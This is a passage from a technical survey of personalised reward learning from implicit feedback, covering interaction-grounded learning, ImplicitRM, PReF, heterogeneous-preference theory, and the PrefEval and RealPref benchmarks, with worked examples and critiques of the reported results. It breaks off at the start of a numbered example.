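The personalised method trains a model to predict which response the system showed, given only the user and the feedback. The response shown is already known, so these predictions can be checked without anyone labelling the data. Earlier versions compared feedback across users, but the personalised method can't rely on that comparison because each user may react differently.

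To see why this helps, start with Bayes' rule. Let P(a | x) be the probability that the system shows response a to user x. After feedback y, the probability that it had shown a is

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) × P(y | a, x) / P(y | x)

Next, split P(y | a, x) according to the hidden reward r. By assumption, once the user and r are fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the response, so P(y | r, a, x) becomes P(y | r, x). Applying Bayes' rule to that term gives

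P(a | x, y) = Σᵣ P(r | x, y) × [ P(r | a, x) × P(a | x) / P(r | x) ]

The term before the bracket is what we can learn from the feedback about the user's satisfaction. The bracket is the probability that the system had shown a, given that level of satisfaction. Feedback can therefore help identify the response only through the reward, so feedback that makes some responses much more likely than before must carry information about the reward.

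"Much more likely" means **more than twice the prior**, where the prior is P(a | x), the probability before the feedback. This rule needs two conditions. When the system follows a reference policy, such as choosing at random, the user must be indifferent (r = 0) more than half the time. The feedback must also reveal r without error. If r is 0, the formula reduces to

P(a | x, y) = P(r = 0 | a, x) × P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x)

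The first factor is at most 1 and the denominator is more than a half, so when r is 0, the result cannot exceed twice P(a | x). If the result does exceed that bound, r is not 0.

Suppose a system chooses at random among ten styles of answer, each with a prior of 10%. A user likes two of them and types "ok" after those and "thanks" after the others. After an "ok", each of the two liked styles has a probability of 50%, five times its prior. After a "thanks", each of the other eight has a probability of 12.5%, only 1.25 times its prior. Under this method, "ok" therefore counts as this user's sign of approval, although most people would guess the opposite. This happens because "ok" depends strongly on what the system showed, not because it is rare.

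Without the first condition, the system could learn the user's preferences backwards. If she liked six styles out of ten, each liked style would have a probability of 16.7% after an "ok", and each of the others would have a probability of 25% after a "thanks". Only "thanks" would pass the threshold.

Users can also be dissatisfied, not just satisfied or indifferent. When Maghakian and colleagues tried the two-state method on data from a real product, it sometimes maximised feedback that was obviously negative. Users ignore most of what they see, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong liking, and the method detects both without distinguishing them. They therefore use three reward states: 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent or inattentive, and −1 for dissatisfied. To separate the two extremes, a developer must supply a "definitely negative" signal that satisfied users never give and dissatisfied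 users sometimes do, such as a click on a dislike button.

The method then gives each reaction a reward as follows:

- If the probability of the response is at most twice its prior, the reward is 0.
- If it is more than twice the prior and the feedback is definitely negative, the reward is −1/α, where α is the proportion of dissatisfied reactions that carry the negative signal.
- If it is more than twice the prior and the feedback is anything else, the reward is 1.

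The larger penalty for a dislike corrects for counting a dissatisfied user's silence or skip as 1. Suppose one dissatisfied reaction in five is a press of the dislike button, so α is 0.2. The press counts as −5 and the other four reactions count as 1 each, which gives an average of −0.2. A response that annoys people therefore scores below one that leaves them indifferent, even though most of them never press the button. The developer has to choose α, because the method does not learn it.

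### Tests of the personalised method

Maghakian and colleagues first checked whether the method could learn opposite conventions. They turned a dataset for classifying forest cover into a simulation with 100 users and 100 words. Half the words were good and half bad, but half the users used them with the opposite meanings. The model separated both the words and the users cleanly into two groups, using the context, the system's own choices and the words it got back.

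In another simulation, dissatisfied users pressed dislike 20% of the time and otherwise skipped. The researchers assigned no meaning to skips in advance. The two-state method alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. The three-state method learned to avoid annoying them, though more slowly when dislikes were rarer. The researchers designed the simulation so that every reaction revealed the reward perfectly, and they note that real data does not meet this condition because people sometimes press things by accident.

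They also simulated readers of five American news outlets, using real Facebook posts and treating the angry reaction as definitely negative. For comparison, they trained one system to maximise emoji reactions and another to maximise comments, both modelled on reward rules that Facebook had used. Both systems' results varied widely between the five groups of readers, and the comment-based system increased dissatisfaction in three of them. The three-state method performed well for all five. However, the researchers decided which posts had pleased or annoyed readers partly from the recorded reactions, so the simulation is better evidence that the method can handle different styles of reaction than it is that real readers were happier.

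The test closest to real use came from an image recommendation product with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. Maghakian and colleagues compared the method with the existing system, which used a reward function that engineers had designed by hand. In the table, 1 means no change from that system, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
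|---|---|---|---|
| Three reward states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| Two reward states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

With two states, dislikes rose by about a third, much as the simulation had suggested. With three states, every interval includes 1, so the test showed no clear difference from the hand-designed reward. Maghakian and colleagues first call the two methods equivalent but later write that theirs outperforms the hand-designed reward, which these figures don't support. Matching the hand-designed reward is still useful, because engineers usually tune such rewards by trial and error. In data from another period, the three-state method clearly beat a system trained on clicks alone, with relative dislikes of 0.918 against 1.311. It even got slightly more clicks, 1.010 against 0.979.

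None of these figures measures satisfaction directly, since the product had no independent record of it. Maghakian and colleagues also state that the production data did not include user information, so it is unclear how much the system learned about how individual users react, rather than what clicks and dislikes mean for people in general.

### What the later proofs add

Maghakian and colleagues offered no guarantee that their method would find a good policy. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first proofs for the personalised version, using two reward states, in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They show that the regret of two new algorithms, which is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy, grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving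 it takes about eight times as many rounds. Both algorithms also begin with a period of random responses, which real users would have to put up with.

The proofs still assume that a user's reactions do not depend on the response once satisfaction is fixed. They also require the functions available to the system to include the true average reward and an error-free decoder. For every context, the average rewards of the K possible actions must add up to less than K/2, and at least one action must have a high enough average reward to stand out.

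Zhang and colleagues also found that a small error near the fixed threshold can turn a reward of 1 into 0, which matters because a system can only estimate the probability that it showed a given response. They replace the threshold with a ramp, so that the estimated reward rises gradually with the probability. In their test with five answers per question, each with a prior of 0.2, the estimated reward rises from 0 at a probability of 0.3 to 1 at 0.4. An estimate of 0.39 instead of 0.41 would lose the whole reward under a fixed threshold of 0.4, but only a tenth of it with the ramp. If the probabilities are exact, the ramp never overestimates a reward and is correct for the best action, so a policy that maximises the estimate also maximises the true reward.

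In a version of the digit task where the meaning of the feedback depended on the digit shown, the ramp raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% for one algorithm and from 89.4% to 90.3% for the other. These gains are small compared with the variation between the four runs, where standard deviations ranged from 1.5 to 5 points, so the theory supports the ramp more strongly than the experiments do.

The five-answer test comes closer to personalised alignment. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. For each one, a large language model wrote a good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad answers. The large model then simulated the user's written reactions, satisfied for the good answer and dissatisfied for the others. The researchers trained a third model, Llama 3 8B, on half of the questions to predict from a reaction whether a particular answer was the one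 shown. On the other half, the system used the resulting reward estimates to learn which answers to choose, and its true reward rose even though it learned without access to that reward.

Four out of five answers were bad by design, because the theory requires most answers to be bad. A current chatbot's answers are mostly acceptable, so a user may well be satisfied more than half the time, which would violate the assumption that breaks the symmetry. That assumption seems much safer for image feeds, where people scroll past most items, than for chat.

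*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the proofs to interactions with several steps, where the user reacts only at the end. An example is a conversation in which the system asks a clarifying question before it answers. The regret now grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so halving the average loss takes about sixteen times as many rounds. Part of the added regret comes from learning how to reach each possible final situation often enough to study the reactions there.

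Conversations with several steps create another ambiguity, because they may reach a dead end where every response is equally good or bad. The feedback then does not depend on the system's response, so guessing the response from the feedback works no better than chance. This lets the system recognise a dead end but not learn its value, so it has no basis for deciding whether to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues show that the developer must supply that value, and suggest zero for a failure such as "I don't know". With that value supplied, their system reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1 on simulated restaurant and cinema bookings, where a language model had written the wrong options.

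### What theory requires

These theoretical results show that some mapping is necessary, because the same behaviour fits many different rewards, and that the signal alone cannot determine which mapping is right. They do not prove that a developer has to learn the mapping from data, since a written rule, like the one Breese and colleagues used for website visits, is also a mapping. Guan and colleagues' claim that implicit preferences require data-driven learning is incomplete, because learning also needs an anchor, a piece of knowledge from outside the signal.

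The anchor can be small. In the personalised method, a developer needs to know only that most responses leave a user indifferent and that one button means displeasure. The system can then learn what hundreds of other reactions mean. That button is explicit feedback in the recommender sense, so a method designed to avoid relying on such feedback still needs a little of it. But even a small anchor can do a lot of damage if it is wrong, as with the user who liked six styles out of ten.

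Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to stated preferences. Typing "more technical detail" into a settings box is behaviour, and considered only as behaviour, it fits any reward function. A system treats it as a liking for detail because the words mean that in English and the user is presumably sincere. Direct scoring therefore also relies on a link between behaviour and reward, but a shared language provides that link in advance for every user, whereas copying a paragraph or closing a window has no such agreed meaning.

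## Simulations in which the true preference is known

A developer who has fitted a mapping from copies or choices to rewards cannot check it against a log of user behaviour, because the log records what users copied or chose but not how much they liked it. Developers usually hold back part of the log instead and test how well the system predicts it. Liu, Reiner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* that this test gives a recommender credit only for items that users went on to click. Users may never have heard of the less popular items, so the fact that they didn't click on them is weak evidence about their taste.

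In a simulation, researchers generate the signals from known preferences by a fixed rule, so they can check the rewards a method recovers against those preferences. But a good result may mean only that the method and the rule share assumptions.

### Older ways of handling silence

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008), a paper on recommender systems, notes that records of purchases and viewing contain little evidence about what people dislike. Its solution, which Liu and colleagues summarise, splits each record into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the user has ever clicked on the item and 0 if not. The confidence is 1 + βx, where x is the number of clicks and the developer tunes β. If β is 2, an item without clicks has a confidence of 1, so it counts as a weak dislike, while an item with one click has a confidence of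 3 and an item with five clicks has 11.

The model gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts the preference as the dot product of the two lists. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its confidence. Suppose that ten users whom the model cannot tell apart come across an item, and two of them click on it once each. The best prediction for all ten is the weighted average, (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 8 × 1) = 0.43, instead of the plain average of 0.2. With a β of 9, it would be 0.71. The difference comes only from the developer's choice of β, since the users and their clicks are the same.

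Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *SamWalker++* that developers usually set such weights by hand, and too coarsely, because some users ignored an item they disliked and others never knew it existed. They build on an earlier "exposure" model, in which a user decides whether to consume an item only if they come across it. They estimate whether a user knew about an item from whether similar users consumed it. The exposure model has the same two-part form as the copying model Y = Y* × T. But a chatbot user has nearly always seen the response, so exposure can't explain why they didn't copy it.

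Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) introduced in *BPR*, compares items instead of assigning a value to missing feedback. *Implicit Feedback Deep Collaborative Filtering Product Recommendation System* (2020) explains that each training example contains a user, an item the user acted on, and an item drawn at random from the rest. The model learns to score the first item above the second for that user. This assumes that the user likes an unclicked item less than a clicked one, but not necessarily that they dislike it. The assumption is reasonable for two films, but it fails for the factual answer and the conversational reply discussed earlier, where more readers liked the reply but far fewer copied it.

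### Estimating liking and acting together

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for cases like these. A language model, which stays fixed during training, turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks then read this list. One estimates p, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the action propensity. ImplicitRM treats the four combinations of liking and acting as hidden groups and works with their probabilities:

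1. Estimate p and t for every response in a batch of records.
2. Assign the records to groups. A copy always belongs to "liked it and acted". For a missing copy, the probability is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt) for "liked it but did not act", (1 − p)t / (1 − pt) for "disliked it but would have acted", and (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt) for neither.
3. Hold these probabilities fixed and adjust the first network towards the resulting mixture of likes and dislikes, and the second towards the resulting mixture of active and passive users.
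4. Repeat with the next batch, using the adjusted networks.

Suppose a reader has a probability p = 0.6 of liking a conversational reply and, if they like it, a probability t = 0.2 of copying it. If they don't copy it, the probability that they liked it is 0.6 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.12) = 0.55, so the record counts as 0.55 of a like and 0.45 of a dislike. For a factual answer with the same p but a t of 0.9, a missing copy counts as only 0.13 of a like.

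Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated responses, using the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of ratings at the median into likes and dislikes, generated copies from the likes, and trained on the copies alone. The table gives R² on responses held back for testing, where 1 means perfect recovery of the hidden labels and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

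| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| BPR | 0.086 | 0.384 | 0.523 |
| Best rival on that dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM beats counting silence as dislike by a wide margin, but it beats the best rival by only 0.03 to 0.05 in R². SelectMix, a rival method, had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. BPR did worse than the simple baseline on two datasets, perhaps partly because R² depends on the level of each score, whereas BPR learns only the order.

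The lead over the baseline also depends on how many satisfied users act. On UltraFeedback, it shrank from about 0.65, when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, to about 0.10, when they copied 90%. At 90%, users nearly always dislike the responses they don't copy, so there is little to correct.

In two further runs, Wang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. One run set the probability of "liked it but did not act" to zero, and the other froze the propensity network. R² fell in both, to 0.22 and 0.24 on HelpSteer, 0.39 and 0.45 on UltraFeedback, and 0.65 and 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper's text and table differ on which results belong to which run.

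In the run without the "liked it but did not act" group, every response that was not copied counts as a full dislike, and the preference network has exactly the same training objective as the baseline. Yet both runs scored well above the baseline on all three datasets. Some of ImplicitRM's lead therefore probably comes from tuning or other implementation details rather than from how it treats responses that were not copied.

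### How hard the simulated problem was

The rule for generating copies made the simulated problem easier than the one that motivated the method. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a simulated user always acts on a liked response and acts on a disliked one half the time. The rate for disliked responses has no effect, because they never produce a copy. The researchers then hide or restore copies at random to adjust the share of likes that produce one, so every liked response is equally likely to produce a copy, whether it answers a factual question or continues a chat.

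Suppose users like one response 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and copy 30% of the responses they like. The copy rates are then 27% and 15%, which understate how often users like each response but rank the two correctly. In the example of the factual answer and the conversational reply, the copy rates rank them incorrectly. The simulation mainly tests whether ImplicitRM can correct scores that are too low. To test whether it can also correct the ranking, researchers would need to simulate users who copy factual answers more readily than chat replies they like equally.

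This also weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that action propensities differ between responses, which they infer from the run with the frozen propensity network. If the network was frozen at the wrong value, results would get worse even if every liked response had the same propensity.

Repeated updates alone can't resolve the ambiguity between liking and acting. In the earlier example, 20% of readers copy a response. If the networks start with a p of 0.8 and a t of 0.25, a missing copy counts as 0.75 of a like, and the new estimate of p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, the same as before. If they start with a p of 0.25 and a t of 0.8, a missing copy counts as 0.0625 of a like, and p stays at 0.25. The result depends on the starting values and on what the networks have learned from similar responses. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover this because it assumes the group probabilities are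 correct.

The fixed language model may also have helped. By default it was itself a reward model, so its summaries of responses may already have reflected people's judgements. This can't be the whole explanation, because ImplicitRM also beat the baseline when Wang and colleagues used ordinary language models. With Qwen3 8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, it scored 0.755 and the baseline scored 0.479.

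The simulation also never produced a copy of a disliked response. ImplicitRM counts every copy as a certain like, so it would wrongly record a like when a user copies a wrong answer to complain about it. Wang and colleagues leave such errors to future work. The simulation also left out differences between users. The model takes only a prompt and a response as input, and the "true preference" it recovers is a rating of general quality or, for PKU-SafeRLHF, of harm. A developer could add the user to the inputs of both networks, but each user would provide very few copies to learn from.

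Wang and colleagues also used the rewards learned on PKU-SafeRLHF to train language models. On WildGuardMix, a set of prompts on harmful topics, Qwen2.5 7B gave safe responses 76.5% of the time when trained with the baseline's rewards, 84.1% with SelectMix's and 88.3% with ImplicitRM's. Another language model judged the responses and counted refusals as safe. All three safety tests consist of harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the trained models also began to refuse reasonable ones.

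### Choices between two responses

When a user has to choose between two responses, there is no silence to interpret. In Guan and colleagues' terms the choice is still implicit, because it doesn't show which quality decided it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a method called PReF for learning individual rewards from such choices. It scores a response y to a prompt x for user i as

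rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y)

The φs are features of the response, and the λs are the user's weights. This is the same sum as in direct scoring, except that the weights come from the user's choices instead of a stated preference. The features also come from data, as whatever numbers best explain many people's choices, and nobody decides in advance that one of them stands for length or humour.

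PReF assumes that a user chooses the first of two responses with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which people usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close. Suppose a user's weights on two features are (1, −1). If the first response's features minus the second's are (0.5, −0.5), the difference in reward, r₁ − r₂, is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1, and the user picks the first response with probability σ(1), or about 0.73.

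The system infers the weights by applying the same formula in reverse. A user with the opposite weights, (−1, 1), would pick the first response with probability 0.27. Suppose the user has one of these two sets of weights, and both are equally likely at first. One such choice then raises the probability of (1, −1) to 73%, and three raise it to 95%. Real users can have many other weights, so the system needs more answers to infer them in the same way.

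After that, the system can score responses that the user has never seen. For example, with estimated weights of (1, −1), new responses with features (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.4) score 0.4 and 0.7, so the system should prefer the second. The score is again a dot product, and learning was needed only to get the features and weights.

Developers first learn the features from a group of users who have judged the same pairs of responses:

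1. Put the choices in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and write 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if not.
2. Approximate the grid by the product of two smaller grids, one with a few numbers for each user and the other with a few for each pair. These are rough weights and features.
3. Train a language model to predict the rough features from the text, so that it can produce features for new responses too.
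4. Adjust the model and the users' weights together until they explain the choices as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so it avoids the unstable results that Shenfeld and colleagues had to guard against when fitting features and weights together.

Different features and weights can produce the same rewards. In the example above, a developer could replace the two features with their sum and difference. The feature differences would change from (0.5, −0.5) to (0, 1), and the user's weights from (1, −1) to (0, 1), but the difference in reward would still be 1. Choices can therefore determine the rewards without determining what any single weight means. A user can read and correct a statement such as "more technical detail", but not a weight of −1 on an unnamed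 feature. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each main direction and describe the difference. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched some of the traits used to create the data.

Two related methods represent the user differently. Variational preference learning (VPL) turns a user's past choices into a numerical code, which the reward model takes as input along with the response. PAL gives each user a point in a space of responses and scores a response by its distance from that point. A third method, LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025), uses almost the same structure, with shared features and a separate set of weights for each user.

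### How many answers a new user must give

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. GPT-4o played each user and chose between two responses to each of 100 prompts. The researchers tested the methods on users and prompts excluded from training. Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 percentage points.

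| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper isn't clear about what these percentages measure. In the text they are AUC, a measure of how well the estimated rewards separate preferred responses from rejected ones, but in the table's caption they are win rates against the original model's responses. Guessing would give about 50% on either measure. PReF and VPL perform equally well after five answers, but only PReF continues to improve after ten.

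PReF needs fewer answers from each user mostly because the features are shared across users. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed to perform similarly. With five answers, PReF did better than a pooled reward model. More features help describe users, but they also mean estimating more weights from the same answers. In a test with 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features.

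The choice of questions also matters. If the first few pairs differed mainly in length, another such pair would add little, and a pair that differs in formality would be more useful. PReF tracks which combinations of weights remain uncertain and produces pairs that differ along the most uncertain one. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random questions.

These numbers come from favourable conditions. Each simulated user had exactly two fixed traits, which a weighted sum can represent well, and the instructions for writing and judging the responses used the same list of traits. A single set of weights would not fit a real user who wants detail at work and brevity at home.

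A second simulation used richer profiles. They came from PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people's opinions of chatbots, along with their values, backgrounds and the instructions they would give a chatbot. PReF requires different people to judge the same pairs of responses, which PRISM's participants had not done, so GPT-4o played the participants and produced about 110,000 choices. PReF's responses beat non-personalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Responses generated with the participant's own written instructions in the prompt beat non-personalised ones 61.9% of the time.

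This comparison varied how the preferences were used as well as where they came from, so it doesn't by itself show that inferred preferences work better than stated ones. Shenfeld and colleagues put the written instructions in a prompt and relied on the model to follow them, rather than converting them into a vector or using them to score responses. PReF's inferred weights, however, steered the writing towards a high reward. The profiles GPT-4o used to make its choices also included the written instructions, so PReF was learning from choices that partly reflected the participants' stated preferences.

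Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical subjects at Harvard and MIT. The features came from the 84 simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 questions that PReF chose, then compared 15 personalised responses with GPT-4o's default ones, without knowing that the task had changed. The personalised responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some volunteers almost always preferred them, while others were close to indifferent.

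This suggests that features learned from simulated users can be useful for real people. But each personalised response was a revision of the default one, chosen from a large pool of revisions, and the volunteers didn't see revisions made for someone else's tastes. So some of the advantage may come from the revisions being better for everyone.

### How different the users must be

To learn individual weights, a system needs to know which choices came from the same person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that anonymous choices aren't even enough to learn the average reward. In one of their examples, three equally common types of user assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

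| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, because types A and C usually prefer it to the short one, and types B and C usually prefer it to the long one. The percentages in all three comparisons would be the same if every user gave the medium summary a reward of about 0.013 and the other two a reward of zero, but then the medium summary would be the best for all of them.

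Labels showing who made each choice would distinguish the two populations. In the first, a type A user picks long over short 98% of the time, while in the second everyone chooses between them at random. Shirali and colleagues also found that knowing only that two choices came from the same person allows a partial correction.

Labels may not be enough to learn the features if the users are too alike. Kang's *Personalized Alignment Revisited* uses the same model of shared features and personal weights as PReF and examines when choices reveal enough about the features to find each user's best response. Suppose there are two features, and the only users have weights (1, −1) and (2, −2). If the system overestimates both features of a response by 2, the errors cancel for both users, so their choices can't reveal the mistake. This is harmless if the weights are exact, but if the system estimates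 the first user's weights as (1, −0.9), the same mistake adds 0.2 to the response's score for that user.

Kang's condition is that every combination of features that could change somebody's best response must matter to at least one user. The condition is met if the users' weights span all the features, because then no combination is irrelevant to everybody. In this example, adding a user with weights (1, 0) would be enough. If the condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but if it fails, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so the average regret per round could still shrink towards zero.

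It's less clear that the diversity condition can fail under the paper's other assumptions. Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats every alternative by a fixed minimum, and that the set of possible models is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its own limits. If two models have nearly the same weights, and their features differ only in ways that no user's choices can reveal, they give every user nearly the same scores. With a fixed minimum gap, they should then also give the same best responses. These assumptions therefore seem to imply the diversity condition, which would mean that the result for insufficiently diverse users applies to nobody. Kang's main theorem about learning from a fixed set of past choices fits this reading, since it relies on the other assumptions without mentioning diversity.

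The simulations in this preprint don't settle the matter. Kang created ten users with ten features and ran a learner for 400,000 rounds at each of three settings. Nearly all the regret came early, as the theory predicts for diverse users. These users were diverse by Kang's own measure, but Kang didn't compare them with a group that wasn't. Each user also supplied about 40,000 choices, because the learner had to find both the features and the weights. PReF's new users gave a few dozen answers at most, because PReF had already learned the features from other users.

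The need for diversity is easier to see with newcomers, although Kang's theorems assume a fixed set of users and don't cover them. If someone with weights (1, 1) joins the users with weights (1, −1) and (2, −2), her reward depends entirely on the sum of the two features, and the earlier users' choices contain no information about that sum. Asking her more questions improves the estimate of her weights but doesn't correct the features. Similarly, a system trained only on engineers who all like terse, serious answers might have no feature for humour, so it could fail to give jokes to a new user who wants them, even after she answers a hundred questions. This problem didn't arise in PReF's simulation because the 84 simulated users covered every combination of two traits from the list.

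## Language models given preferences stated, implied or inferred

PReF stores a user's preferences as weights on learned, unnamed features. A developer could instead leave the user's earlier messages in the prompt and let the language model work out what the user wants. Researchers have tested whether models use hints as well as plain statements by having imaginary users express the same preference in different ways and then ask a question where it matters.

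### PrefEval

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, a set of test tasks with 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics such as travel and shopping. Each preference comes with a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. Zhao and colleagues wrote each preference in three forms, which gives 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions:

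- In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence.
- In the choice-based form, the assistant offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them.
- In the persona-driven form, the user reveals the preference in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else.

They then inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, taken from real chatbot logs, between the preference and the question. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer was helpful and respected the preference. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found errors in 5%.

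Six models from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families did badly even when the user had stated the preference outright. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns of unrelated conversation, and most were below 10% after ten. Zhao and colleagues also tried three newer models on questions about restaurants, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences:

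| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, Gemini could nearly always follow the preference but rarely did so without a reminder. The six older models showed a similar gap. At the same distance and without a reminder, they picked the one suitable option out of four 42% to 74% of the time, but few of their written answers respected the preference. Stating a preference is therefore not enough to get a personalised response, because the model also has to recognise that the preference applies to the question.

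Zhao and colleagues compared the three forms only with the reminder in place. Both implicit forms were harder than the explicit one, even in short conversations. Of the two implicit forms, Claude and Llama models did worse on the persona-driven one, and Mistral models did worse on the choice-based one.

These scores are for models from 2024 and earlier, and no PrefEval results appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* reports later results for a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with PrefEval as the test of explicit preferences. The model followed 37.5% of preferences by default, 62.5% when told to reason step by step, and 68.8% after special training.

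### RealPref

PrefEval's implicit forms are not very implicit, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Natural Personalization*. In one of PrefEval's choice-based conversations, the user says that documentaries don't interest them and asks for a comedy or a thriller. In a persona-driven one, the user asks for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance. A system could copy either preference into a profile almost word for word, so these forms test whether a model can find a statement much more than whether it can interpret a hint.

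Guo and colleagues' own test, RealPref, has 100 invented users with ten preferences each. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, with each preference in four versions. For a user who would rather dance than go to the gym, they work roughly like this:

1. **Direct statement:** the user says so in one message.
2. **Contextualised mention:** the user says so in passing, during a conversation about a related topic.
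3. **Stylistic expression:** the user avoids words such as "like" and "prefer", but wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day.
4. **Experience feedback:** the user plans to try the gym in one session, admits to giving up in another, and reports in a third that a dance class feels great.

The user finally asks an open question, such as how to stay active. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. On a sample of 100 answers, its scores correlated with a human judge's at 0.88.

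Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reminders and with about 37,000 tokens of conversation. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, scores fell significantly with each step from direct statement to stylistic expression, except that the last two versions didn't differ significantly on all three ratings. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only the direct statement differed from the rest. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, no two versions differed significantly on all three ratings. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models rarely use preferences in open answers, so how the user expressed them matters less. If so, a small gap between stated and implied preferences can mean that a model uses neither.

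With hints spread over several sessions, the two GPT-5 models also scored lower each time the history was lengthened, from 2,000 up to 142,000 tokens. Their scores fell again when the researchers kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved much of the unrelated conversation to the end, which put the hints further from the question.

A simpler test suggests that most of the difficulty lies in finding and using the hints. Guo and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, only the relevant conversation and asked whether a particular option would suit the user. It was right 97% of the time for stylistic expression and 95% for experience feedback, compared with 55% when it saw no conversation. But the researchers had also used this test to improve their data, so they could have fixed hints that were too obscure, and real users' hints aren't checked this way.

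They ran the same check on multiple-choice questions. Without seeing any conversation, the model picked the right option out of four 56% of the time, probably because the three wrong options often had something in common. PrefEval's questions also have one suitable option and three unsuitable ones, so its multiple-choice scores may be too high for the same reason.

RealPref also includes 300 preferences that the user never expresses but that follow from others. For example, a user who avoids classic restaurants and hotel chains probably won't enjoy formulaic blockbusters. Models did worse on these than on expressed preferences. Direct scoring would also be difficult, because a user who has said nothing about films has no stance on them in the preference vector. To score a film, the system would need either a broader dimension, such as novelty, or a learned link between tastes in food and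 films.

### From history to profile

A system can use implicit signals in two ways. End-to-end systems map the user's history directly to a response or a reward, while preference inference first turns the history into explicit preferences. Guan and colleagues favour inference because end-to-end systems often make it hard to see or control what they have learned about the user.

The three steps of preference inference are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a system has a record of three choices by the biologist who likes technical detail:

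1. The system fixes the dimensions, here technical detail and length.
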